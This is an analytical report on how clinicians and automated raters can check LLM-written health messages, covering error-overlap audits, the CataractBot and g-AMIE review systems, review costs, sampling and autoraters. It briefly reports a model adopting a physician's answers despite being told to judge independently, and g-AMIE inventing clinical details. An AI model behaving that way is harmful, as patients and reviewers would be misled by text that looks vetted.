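A second opinion helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this before it adopts an LLM. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model gets the same information. Evaluators score both against a reference answer agreed in advance and sort the cases into four groups. Amoei and colleagues illustrate the method with invented results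 for 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

In the example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about seven in 1,000. Both are wrong in 15 of the 1,000 cases (1.5%), about 2.1 times as many, so the clinician and the model tend to make errors on the same cases.

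For a reviewer, the "model wrong" column matters most. The clinician working alone gets 60 of those 75 cases right, so even a reviewer who never deferred to the model could catch at most 80% of its errors, compared with 90.5% if the errors were independent. Suppose these reviewers caught only a third of the errors, as Biro's physicians did. They would miss 50, of which at most 15 could be shared errors. At least 35 would be errors that the clinician could have recognised.

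Clinicians and AI are likely to make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that the breast lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. LLMs are trained on text written by people and may reproduce their habits of reasoning. A badly fitted watch also gives the model and the reviewer the same false reading. However, a comparison on 2,133 written cases found that models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. Adding a physician may therefore provide more independent judgement than adding a second LLM.

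The hospital would set its limit before the audit. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. Here, that limit is 0.86%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, entirely above the limit, so the tool fails. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have needed more cases or a narrower use for the tool.

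The drawback is that the audit needs many cases. Even if their errors were independent, a clinician and a model with these error rates would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Every case needs an unaided clinician and an agreed answer, and the hospital should repeat the audit after any material change to the model. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that has done this with a hospital's own cases. Agreed answers would also be hard to reach for health narratives, because evaluators can establish the week's average heart rate but may never learn whether stress raised it.

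### Judging before reading the narrative

An audit can measure how independently a reviewer judges, but a reviewer who always reads the model's answer first may soon lose that independence. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's, or at least in parallel. When the two judgements disagree, a second clinician decides independently.

The best evidence for this order comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its answers. LLM explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians'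 accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but they too deferred more when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly when an LLM explanation came with it.

These physicians resisted bad advice better than those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, possibly because a doctor can compare an explanation with a photograph at a glance, while checking a written case takes minutes. If so, reviewers who see the week's heart rates in a clear chart should resist a wrong narrative better than reviewers who see them in a spreadsheet.

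Judging the readings before opening the narrative could also make omissions easier to catch. Suppose a reviewer sees only the 70-year-old's readings and writes, "Heart rate up since Friday, Thursday missing, cause unknown," then opens a narrative that discusses only sleep. The reviewer can find the omissions by comparing two short texts, instead of having to notice unprompted that something is absent. No trial has tested this on health narratives, but it follows from how omissions escape notice.

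The model shouldn't see the reviewer's note either. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the physician, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The physician's answers influenced the AI even though it had been told to analyse the case independently. A service that used an LLM to compare the reviewer's note with the narrative could get agreement for the same reason.

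In the same trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Over 100 cases, that is between 95 minutes and about two and a half hours of extra work. A weekly narrative is simpler than a diagnostic puzzle, so judging first might add less time, but a reviewer who has only a minute per text could not spare even half the time added in the trial.

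Reading the data before the AI's text may also lower the quality of review. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to a decision about care. The AI was usually right, so starting from its answer usually helped. But reviewers need to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong, and the trial did not score those separately. To choose between the two orders, a service would need to plant errors in some narratives, randomly assign reviewers to read the text or the data first, and count both the errors they catch and the correct texts they make worse.

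## Expert review in two tested systems

Studies that plant errors in texts measure how well clinicians check them, but not how long patients wait for the check or what happens to the correction afterwards. Two research teams have built systems in which physicians check what an LLM writes to patients. CataractBot, from which Dai and colleagues take their proposed review mechanism, answers immediately and has a doctor check the answer later. Google's g-AMIE withholds its advice until a physician approves it. Neither system explains wearable data, but together they show the drawbacks of each form of review.

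### How CataractBot handles a question

Microsoft Research India and Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore built CataractBot for people about to have cataract surgery and their attendants, usually relatives. It works through WhatsApp in five languages. A patient might ask it, for example, when they can wash their hair after the operation. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *CataractBot*.

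1. GPT-4 classifies the question as medical, logistical or small talk. It then finds the three most relevant passages in a knowledge base of hospital documents and writes an answer from them. If they don't contain the answer, the bot says it doesn't know. The patient gets the reply in about ten seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it.
2. The patient's surgeon receives the question, the answer and a few details about the patient, and taps "Yes" or "No" to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. "Yes" turns the question mark into a green tick. Patient coordinators check answers about scheduling, insurance and other logistics in the same way.
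3. If the surgeon hasn't responded within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. After six hours, both doctors get a reminder.
4. If a doctor taps "No", the patient sees a red cross and a message to wait. The doctor types a correction, which can be as rough as a text message, and GPT-4 combines it with the original answer and sends the result to the patient.
5. Every evening, a senior surgeon receives a spreadsheet of corrections, decides which ones would be useful to other patients and edits them. The system adds them to the knowledge base overnight.

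To save time, the system never shows the combined answer to the doctor who wrote the correction. GPT-4 could therefore garble a correction and send it out with a green tick. The researchers checked 60 random corrections from the later deployment and found that the bot had incorporated all of them properly.

The team considered sending only checked answers, but hospital staff thought patients who had to wait would phone the hospital repeatedly or look for answers online, where nobody would correct what they found.

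### The 24-week deployment

After a pilot with 49 patients and attendants, the hospital used CataractBot for 24 weeks, from December 2023 to May 2024. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues analysed the message logs in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (2024) and later published a fuller breakdown in a medical journal article, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (2025).

Staff signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent 1,992 messages. Seven experts (five doctors and two coordinators) were asked to check the 1,797 answers that were not small talk. They approved 75%, rejected 18%, and never responded to the other 7%. Nearly half of the rejected answers were "I don't know" replies, which left the user without help but did not misinform them.

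Users waited an average of 160 minutes for an expert's verdict. When experts rejected an answer and wrote a correction, they took less than two minutes on average to send it, so almost all of the delay came before anyone looked at the question. Doctors in the pilot said they checked answers during breaks, and one estimated that each took 15 to 20 seconds. To shorten the wait substantially, the hospital would have needed someone on duty to check answers, since a quicker way to read or edit them would have made little difference.

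Experts approved 65.6% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues credit the growing knowledge base for the increase. This is plausible, because most corrections added missing information and the share of "I don't know" replies fell by about eight percentage points. But the study had no control group, and approvals could also have risen because users asked easier questions or experts became less strict.

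A follow-up study suggests that the results of expert review depend on how strict the experts are. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists at two other branches of the hospital to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When the doctors could edit drafts by GPT-4o directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 (23.6%). One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

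This looks like automation bias, but it didn't obviously make the answers worse. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those the ophthalmologists wrote from scratch. Still, an approval in a system like CataractBot may mean only that the doctor found nothing bad enough to correct.

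### Questions that experts left unanswered

Experts left 25.1% of logistical questions and 1.3% of medical questions unresolved, a total of 149. No expert responded to 131 of them. For the other 18, an expert marked the bot's answer as wrong but never sent a correction, so the user saw only a red cross.

Timing explains part of the difference. Most of the neglected logistical questions came on the day before surgery, when people wanted to know what time to arrive. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine suggested questions looking for an answer. The hospital was supposed to phone attendants that day, so coordinators may have assumed the call would answer these questions.

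The other likely reason is that experts gained little from answering patient-specific questions. CataractBot had no access to patients' records or the surgery schedule, so it could not answer "When is my surgery?" A coordinator had to look up the time and type it, and the answer was useless to the next patient. But a doctor who explained which yoga postures are safe after surgery might never have to answer that question again. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that experts often ignored patient-specific questions because the answers could not be added to the knowledge base to reduce their future work.

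Message logs can't show why an expert didn't reply, and the rush before surgery would have left some questions unanswered anyway. But the breakdown in the journal version fits the explanation. Experts never responded to 37% of the logistical questions where the bot had said "I don't know", compared with 19% of those it had tried to answer.

Doctors who did respond to personal questions often lacked the facts to answer them. In the pilot, an attendant asked whether an operation could wait until February. The doctor replied, "Please come and check", which annoyed the attendant because the patient had already had a full eye examination. Another doctor told the researchers it was hard to tell patients what to eat before surgery without knowing whether they had diabetes. The sign-up form had a space for such details, but time was short and none of the pilot's participants provided them.

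### When doctors contradict one another

Doctors in the main deployment also disagreed about how long patients should wait before washing their hair. CataractBot told a user to wait ten days, and a doctor approved the answer. Another doctor changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that correction to the knowledge base. After that, the bot's answer varied between ten days, two weeks and "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. In another case, the operating doctor advised waiting a month before using a sewing machine, and the senior surgeon changed this to about three weeks.

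The approval rate therefore depends partly on which doctor checks the answer. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base, so that patients get advice consistent with their own surgeon's. But two patients who ask the same question could still get different answers, and one doctor in the follow-up study thought a hospital would prefer a single standard.

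Experts would probably disagree more about health narratives. Cardiologists could reasonably differ on whether three days of a raised resting heart rate call for a doctor's appointment or another week of readings. Unless the service sets a common rule, the corrections it gives the system will conflict.

Feedback can also spread an expert's mistake. During the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and CataractBot gave it to three people before the team fixed it. An error in the knowledge base can affect everyone who asks the same question, rather than just one user, and the expert's approval makes it look more reliable.

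### How g-AMIE withholds advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. In July 2025, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues presented a "guardrailed" version, g-AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. g-AMIE uses Gemini 2.0 Flash.

g-AMIE first takes a patient's history by text chat. It asks about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses, forms a list of possible diagnoses without showing it to the patient, and asks further questions to narrow the list. It then summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. A separate component checks every reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the reply up to three times. When one actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE said it could not give a diagnosis.

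After the chat, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. The note contains the patient's account, any measurements or examination findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. A physician sees the transcript, note and message on one screen and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Until then, the patient should receive no diagnosis or treatment advice.

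Evaluators judged that g-AMIE avoided individual advice in 90% of the test conversations. None of the remaining conversations definitely contained medical advice. In a typical one, g-AMIE suggested that the patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

### What the physicians' edits did

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 invented scenarios with patient actors. Each actor also played the same scenario with an early-career primary care physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Experienced physicians reviewed all the notes and messages without knowing who or what had written them. A separate group of physicians then judged the notes and messages before and after the reviewers' edits.

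Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. At that rate, a physician with time for ten consultations could review 16 or 17 cases instead. The saving is an estimate, because the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. Reviewers said that reading and editing took considerable effort, partly because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

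The edits did little for the diagnoses. In 93.3% of scenarios they did not improve diagnostic quality, and in 21.7% they reduced it.

| Effect of edits on g-AMIE's diagnoses | Scenarios (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Improved | 4 |
| No change | 43 |
| Made worse | 13 |

By comparison, edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and ten for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their weaker drafts left more room for improvement. An autorater found the leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two human groups. Even a fairly good reviewer can do more harm than good when most drafts are already right.

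The reviewers were at a disadvantage because they had no training for the task and could not question the patient directly. Some of their edits served purposes that a diagnosis score does not measure. They often added advice about when to seek more urgent care, and their edits improved the follow-up recommendations. Vedadi and colleagues also report that reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up.

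The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93%), but the independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half. In 43.3% of scenarios, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. The physicians' own standards may be debatable, but the approval rate clearly made the review look better than it was.

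One of g-AMIE's mistakes shows why reviewers need to see the source. g-AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note, and therefore listed gallbladder inflammation as a less likely diagnosis. A physician who read only the note would have found the reasoning sensible. The transcript on the same screen contained the missing symptom, just as a chart beside a health narrative would show a heart rate that the text omitted.

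### Later tests with patients

Google has since tested AMIE on real patients, but with a different kind of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report on 100 people who chatted with a version based on Gemini 2.5 up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses without waiting for approval. A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing, could stop it, and spoke with the patient immediately afterwards.

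The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. Three times they added a comment for the patient, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The lack of safety stops is encouraging, but with only 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

Under live supervision, a patient has little time to act on an error, but a physician must attend the whole conversation. Results from live supervision are therefore not evidence about g-AMIE's queue, in which physicians review many finished cases at times that suit them.

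The clinicians who later saw these patients were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read either. Research staff had to email the documents, and a better connection to the clinic's records would probably help.

Google Research announced a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and describes it as ongoing in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Microsoft Research's *CataractBot* page lists more than 500 patients and attendants as users, but gives no newer figures on how well the review works.

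### Delay, exposure and learning

| | CataractBot | g-AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| When the user gets an answer | After about 9 seconds | After a physician approves it |
| Average wait for a checked answer | 160 minutes | Unknown, because the simulation timed the review but not the wait |
| Unchecked text the user sees | Every first answer | The history-taking chat, which should contain no advice |
| If no expert responds | The user keeps the unchecked answer | The user gets no advice |
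| What happens to corrections | Useful ones enter the knowledge base | The published design has no step for learning from them |

CataractBot's records allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the hospital had held every answer until an expert approved it. Excluding the "I don't know" replies, experts approved 1,299 answers and rejected 174. Review before release would have kept those 174 from reaching users uncorrected. It would also have delayed the 1,299 approved answers, between seven and eight for every flawed one caught, by more than two and a half hours on average. Another 83 answers would never have arrived because no expert checked them.

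Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people do while they wait. Many of the 174 answers were incomplete rather than wrong, and someone who gets incomplete advice about yoga a week before surgery can easily wait for a correction. But one user in the pilot read that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous, and was alarmed until a doctor said it was fine. Even a correct answer can come too late. An attendant pointed out that if eye drops are due every two hours, an answer about them is useless if it takes longer than that.

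Suppose the 70-year-old from the earlier example asks about the week at 9:00 on Sunday evening and reads that the raised heart rate "may reflect stress". At CataractBot's average pace, a correction would arrive at 11:40, when the user may already have gone to sleep reassured. If an expert had to review the narrative before release, the user would not get the false reassurance, but might have to wait until Monday for a prompt to call a doctor. Holding the narrative is safer if the user would have sought help without any message, but the delay could do harm if only a message would have prompted them to act.

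Ramjee and colleagues suggest that sending only checked answers may suit high-risk uses such as cancer treatment, and call for a direct comparison of the two approaches. A narrative service could also separate information from advice, as g-AMIE does. It could show the readings at once, with Thursday marked as missing and standard guidance on symptoms that need urgent care, and hold back only the explanation. Users would get the facts sooner, but it would be difficult to decide what counts as an explanation, and three high readings at the end of a chart may worry a user even without one.

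### What newer models would change

Much stronger models have replaced both GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so some of the results are out of date. CataractBot answered "I don't know" to about 19% of questions in Indian languages and 27% of voice messages because of poor translation and transcription. Newer systems probably do both better. A current model would probably also write shorter notes than g-AMIE, with fewer invented details, so reviewers could read them faster. No matter how good the model is, CataractBot would still need hospital staff to supply local facts such as phone numbers and the surgeons' rules for recovery.

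The results about people are likely to hold longer than the results about the models, because a better model won't get surgeons to check WhatsApp between operations, motivate coordinators to answer the same scheduling question repeatedly, or settle how long patients should wait before washing their hair.

It is less clear how better models would change the finding about edits. If drafts contain fewer errors, reviewers have fewer chances to improve them and more chances to make a correct draft worse. But reviewers might learn to leave good drafts alone, especially with training. The g-AMIE result is therefore a reason to measure the effect of edits again with each new model, but a poor basis for predicting the exact percentages.

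### Why personal narratives are the harder case

A health narrative is more like an answer to "When is my surgery?" than to "Can I do yoga after surgery?" because whether it is right depends on one person's data, and the reviewer has to look at those data to check it. The corrected text is of no use to anyone else, and the same user will need a new narrative next week, when there are new readings.

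CataractBot's approval rate probably rose because many patients asked the same general questions. Most narratives would not benefit from such repetition. The senior surgeon in the CataractBot pilot warned that highly personalised answers would add little to the knowledge base, could increase experts' workload and might make them less willing to take part. The hospital did not pay its experts for reviewing. A company can pay its reviewers, but their work would not shrink as it did with CataractBot.

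Narratives could be worse in one respect. CataractBot lacked personal data and usually responded that it didn't know, so both the user and the coordinator could see that something was missing. A narrative model has the readings and can almost always produce a plausible explanation. If the reviewer never reviews that explanation, the user has no sign that an answer is still needed.

A narrative service could also learn from corrections, but it would need a different method from CataractBot's, which stores corrected answers. Reviewers would have to record what caused an error, such as counting a missing night as zero, and engineers would have to fix it. That takes longer than tapping "No" and typing a better sentence, but it might save reviewers work later, a prospect the hospital's coordinators didn't have.

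## How much review a large consumer service can supply

CataractBot's seven experts received about 11 answers a day to check and never responded to 7% of them. A popular app produces far more text. Google says its Health Coach sends subscribers a morning message about their sleep, a breakdown after each workout and a recap in the evening. Android Authority reported that more than 500,000 people tried the coach before its general release. If all of them had received a morning and an evening message on the same day, those messages alone would have totaled more than a million.

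An invented service of that size shows how much expert review is practical.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Narratives sent | 1,000,000 a day |
| Seriously misleading narratives | 1 in 10,000, or 100 a day |
| Time to review one narrative | 3 minutes |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 60% |

A seriously misleading narrative is one that could lead someone to delay necessary care or do something harmful. The true rate of such narratives is unknown. The share that reviewers are assumed to catch is fairly generous, given that the physicians in Biro's study caught a third of the faulty drafts.

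Three minutes may also be too low an estimate. In *How we are building the personal health coach*, Patel and Thng (2025) report over a million human annotations and more than 100,000 hours of human evaluation for Google's coach. If all those hours went into annotating, each annotation took about six minutes. At that rate, all the hour totals below would double.

### Reviewing everything

A million three-minute reviews a day would take 50,000 hours of work daily. If a full-time clinician works 1,800 hours a year, the service would need about 10,000 clinicians. All the human evaluation that Patel and Thng describe would cover two days of these reviews.

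If a clinician's time costs $100 an hour (another assumption), each review costs $5. Reviewing two narratives a day for one subscriber would then cost $300 a month, while Google's subscription starts at $9.99 a month.

Even then, reviewers would miss 40 of the 100 misleading narratives each day. They would also make some sound narratives worse, as physicians did with some of g-AMIE's diagnoses when they edited them. If this happened to just one in 1,000 sound narratives, reviewers would worsen about 1,000 a day while catching 60 misleading ones. Most of the 1,000 changes would probably be minor.

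### What a random sample can find

Suppose the service checks a random sample instead. Let p be the share of narratives that are seriously misleading and s the reviewers' sensitivity. One review finds a misleading narrative with probability ps, because the narrative has to be misleading and the reviewer has to recognise it. The probability that n reviews find none is (1 − ps)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that probability must fall to 5%, which gives

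n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

With perfect reviewers, ps is 0.0001 and the service needs about 30,000 reviews, or 1,500 hours of work. At 60% sensitivity, ps is 0.00006 and it needs about 49,900 reviews, or 2,500 hours. At one-third sensitivity, it would need about 89,900 reviews.

That much work gives reviewers a good chance of finding one misleading narrative, but finding one is little evidence of how common they are. Amoei and colleagues suggest planning for ten expected cases of a harm, which they consider enough to detect a problem but not to measure it precisely. If the harm occurs in 1% of cases, this means reviewing about 1,000 cases. If it occurs in 1 in 10,000, it means reviewing 100,000 with perfect reviewers, or about 167,000 at 60% sensitivity.

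A more affordable programme might review 1,000 narratives a day, which would take 50 hours of work, or six or seven clinicians a day. They would find a misleading narrative about every 17 days. If a software update made such errors ten times as common, they would find one about every 1.7 days.

A single misleading narrative found soon after an update could still be due to chance. The service could investigate whenever reviewers find three or more in ten days. At the normal rate, reviewers would find that many by chance in about 2% of ten-day periods. After a tenfold increase, they would do so in about 94%. This would detect an update this faulty quite reliably, but by the end of the ten days the service would have sent about 10,000 seriously misleading narratives.

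Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If an update only doubled the error rate, reviewers would expect to find 12 errors in 100 days instead of six. Even after those 100 days, a rule that keeps false alarms to about 4% would miss the doubling a third of the time.

Sampling gives individual users almost no protection. Reviewers read one narrative in 1,000 and recognise 60% of the misleading ones they read, so the chance that they catch any given misleading narrative is 0.06%.

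The service could improve these odds by sampling where it expects errors. Suppose half of all misleading narratives come from the 5% with missing days in the data, like the 70-year-old's Thursday. The error rate within that 5% is then 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 reviews a day would find a misleading narrative about every 1.7 days without any change in the software. But this works only if the service guesses correctly where the errors are, and reviewers who look only there learn nothing about the other 95%.

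### Adding an automatic filter

To protect more users, the service has to send reviewers the narratives most likely to be wrong. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, describe using several independent AI checks to clear low-risk texts automatically and pass uncertain or high-risk ones to clinicians. They also consider user complaints and serious incidents unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring this kind of AI.

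Suppose the invented service's filter has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100 misleading narratives. Its specificity is 99%, so it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 sound narratives. Those 9,999 false alarms bring the total to about 10,080 flags a day. Reviewers recognise 60% of the 80 flagged misleading narratives, or 48.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Reviewer hours a day | Misleading narratives caught, of 100 | Hours per catch |
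|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 60 | 833 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 50 | 0.06 | 833 |
| Filter, then review | 10,080 | 504 | 48 | 10.5 |

The filter loses 12 of the 60 catches but cuts the review work by 99%, so the service would need about 100 full-time clinicians instead of 10,000. At $100 an hour, review would cost about $3 a month for a subscriber who gets two narratives a day. That is a large part of a $9.99 subscription, but a company could conceivably pay it. The company could also hold back only the flagged 1% of narratives until a reviewer approves them, so most users would not have to wait.

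The workload depends mainly on specificity, because nearly all narratives are sound. At 95% specificity, the filter would flag about 50,000 narratives a day and reviewers would need 2,500 hours to check them, compared with 54 hours at 99.9%. If a more sensitive setting flagged 90 of the misleading narratives but passed only 98% of the sound ones, reviewers would catch six more errors a day but need another 500 hours.

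### Attention when errors are rare

Only one flagged narrative in 126 is seriously misleading. A clinician who reviews 160 in an eight-hour shift would see one or two of these and could easily finish without recognising any. Sensitivity would probably not stay at 60% under those conditions. If reviewers caught only a third of the misleading narratives, they would find 27 a day instead of 48, in the same number of hours.

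The service could mix known errors into the queue. Adding two hundred a day would create ten more hours of work and raise the share of faulty texts from one in 126 to about one in 37, which might help reviewers stay alert. The service could also use them to estimate the share of errors reviewers catch each day, to within about seven percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers might spot every absurd heart rate and still accept a plausible but wrong sentence about stress.

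The filter also misses 20 misleading narratives a day. These would be very hard to find because they make up only one in 49,500 of the roughly 990,000 narratives the filter passes. If reviewers checked 1,000 of those a day, they would find a misleading one about every 12 weeks. The service therefore can't confirm the filter's 80% sensitivity from ordinary use in any reasonable time, and has to test the filter on known errors as well.

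The figure of 48 also assumes that the filter and the reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose reviewers would recognise 60 of the day's 100 misleading narratives if they saw them all. They would catch all 60 if the filter flagged every one of those, but only 40 if the 20 narratives that the filter misses were all among the 60.

The filter and the reviewers are likely to miss some of the same errors, as clinicians and LLMs are. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. Across a million tests of each version, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In the invented service, complete overlap would let reviewers catch the most errors each day. But reviewers who sampled the unflagged narratives would never recognise an error there, so the filter would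 appear to miss nothing.

### Google's Fitbit evaluation

Google's paper *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company tested a product of this kind. The product, Fitbit Insights explorer, was an experimental feature that answered users' questions about their sleep, activity and heart data. It ran in the United States from October 2024 to February 2025.

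Fifteen clinical raters (physicians and scientists from fields such as cardiology and sleep medicine) judged safety and accuracy. For each answer, they had to assume that the user believed it and acted on it, then rate how severe and how likely any harm would be. This is better than asking whether a text looks safe, because it makes the rater think about what a reassured user might do. Eighteen generalist raters with university degrees judged accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and personalisation.

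The main test set had 385 questions. After the first release, the team used real users' questions to build a set of 415 for an expanded version called Ask Coach. Another 19,490 questions were meant to provoke dangerous, hateful or otherwise unacceptable answers.

Sets of a few hundred questions are large enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. At the invented service's error rate, a set of 385 answers would have about a 4% chance of containing any seriously misleading ones. If perfect raters found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, or nearly 8,000 answers a day for a service that sends a million a day. Winslow and colleagues did not publish how many answers their clinical raters considered harmful.

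The team also tested ways to make raters more consistent. Among the generalists, detailed written guidelines raised the median Krippendorff's alpha from 0.05, almost no agreement beyond chance, to 0.75. In a separate comparison, raters with guidelines but no training reached 0.22. Those who also had a training document reached 0.32, and those who had practice tests with immediate feedback reached 0.80. It is unclear why guidelines alone worked so much better in the first comparison, but practice seems worth the time.

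These figures are for generalists, who did not rate harm. The clinical raters resolved disagreements in live discussions, which a service with 10,000 flags a day could hold for only a few cases. Raters who learn from the same examples may also consistently overlook the same error.

Over five months, 13,300 people used the feature. The team collected 383 survey responses, ran diary studies with 20 people and interviewed 30. Users were unhappy that the feature couldn't discuss some of their data, that some answers were obvious and that they didn't know what to ask. Google responded by adding data types, suggested questions and a memory of earlier conversations. The release was a good way to learn what users wanted, but users can report a missing feature much more easily than a mistaken explanation of their heart rate.

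Winslow and colleagues also built autoraters to extend the human ratings. Some were ordinary programs that measured length and readability. Others used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge harm, factual accuracy, personalisation and tone. The paper recommends using autoraters to monitor well-defined criteria between rounds of human review, and people for subjective or high-risk judgements. It warns that autoraters can favour an answer for its length, format or source, and are poor at predicting what users will find helpful. It gives no figures for how closely the autoraters agreed with the clinicians.

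### Where autoraters match experts

Newer studies give such figures, and on narrow questions the best autoraters now agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a test on 29,511 judgements of whether an answer met one written criterion, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another's.

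Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine LLMs mark short answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 and physicians scored 0.709. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an LLM judge gave the same verdict as trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. Stronger models have appeared since these tests and would probably do at least as well.

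The results are weaker for broader or more subjective judgements. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement with experts in 13 of them, finding a median of 83%. Autoraters reached 89% when they checked individual facts in hospital summaries but 73% on mental-health counselling. Bokov and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. They conclude that developers should validate an autorater separately for each criterion, so a good score for factual completeness would not count as evidence about safety.

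Sometimes the experts don't provide a clear standard to match. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians commonly differ by 30 to 40% or more on a rating task. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests LLMs that explain hospital discharge instructions, LLM judges ranked conversations by quality quite differently from physicians (a correlation of about 0.28). But the physicians' own rankings were unreliable because nearly all the conversations were good.

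Ratings of wearable data have the same problem. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated LLM summaries. They agreed moderately on whether a summary was relevant (an intraclass correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect) but not at all on whether its reasoning was justifiable (−0.09). In the sleep study by Tan and colleagues, the two physicians gave GPT Health an average of 3.80 out of 5 for data accuracy, while the whole panel, which included medical students, gave it 4.08. An autorater trained to match a panel would reproduce that panel's standards, even if they were too lenient.

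Those four physicians disagreed on questions like whether "your heart-rate pattern may reflect stress" is justifiable. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, similarly found that its hardest grading decisions often involved plausible answers that did not specify when to seek emergency care or what follow-up the patient needed.

Agreement figures are also a poor measure of how well an autorater would work as a filter. A filter that never flagged anything would agree with experts on 99.99% of the invented service's narratives. An autorater that wrongly flagged 4.6% of sound narratives, the rate of disagreement in the study with 3,864 rubric items, would produce about 46,000 false alarms a day, which would take 2,300 hours to review. A company needs to know the filter's sensitivity and specificity for serious errors, and none of these comparisons measures them for narratives written from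 a user's own readings.

In the review by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed fairly well with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but much less when researchers had altered the concepts (kappa 0.24). An autorater can therefore do well on a typical sample and badly on the cases a service would use it for, which is a reason to test it with planted errors.

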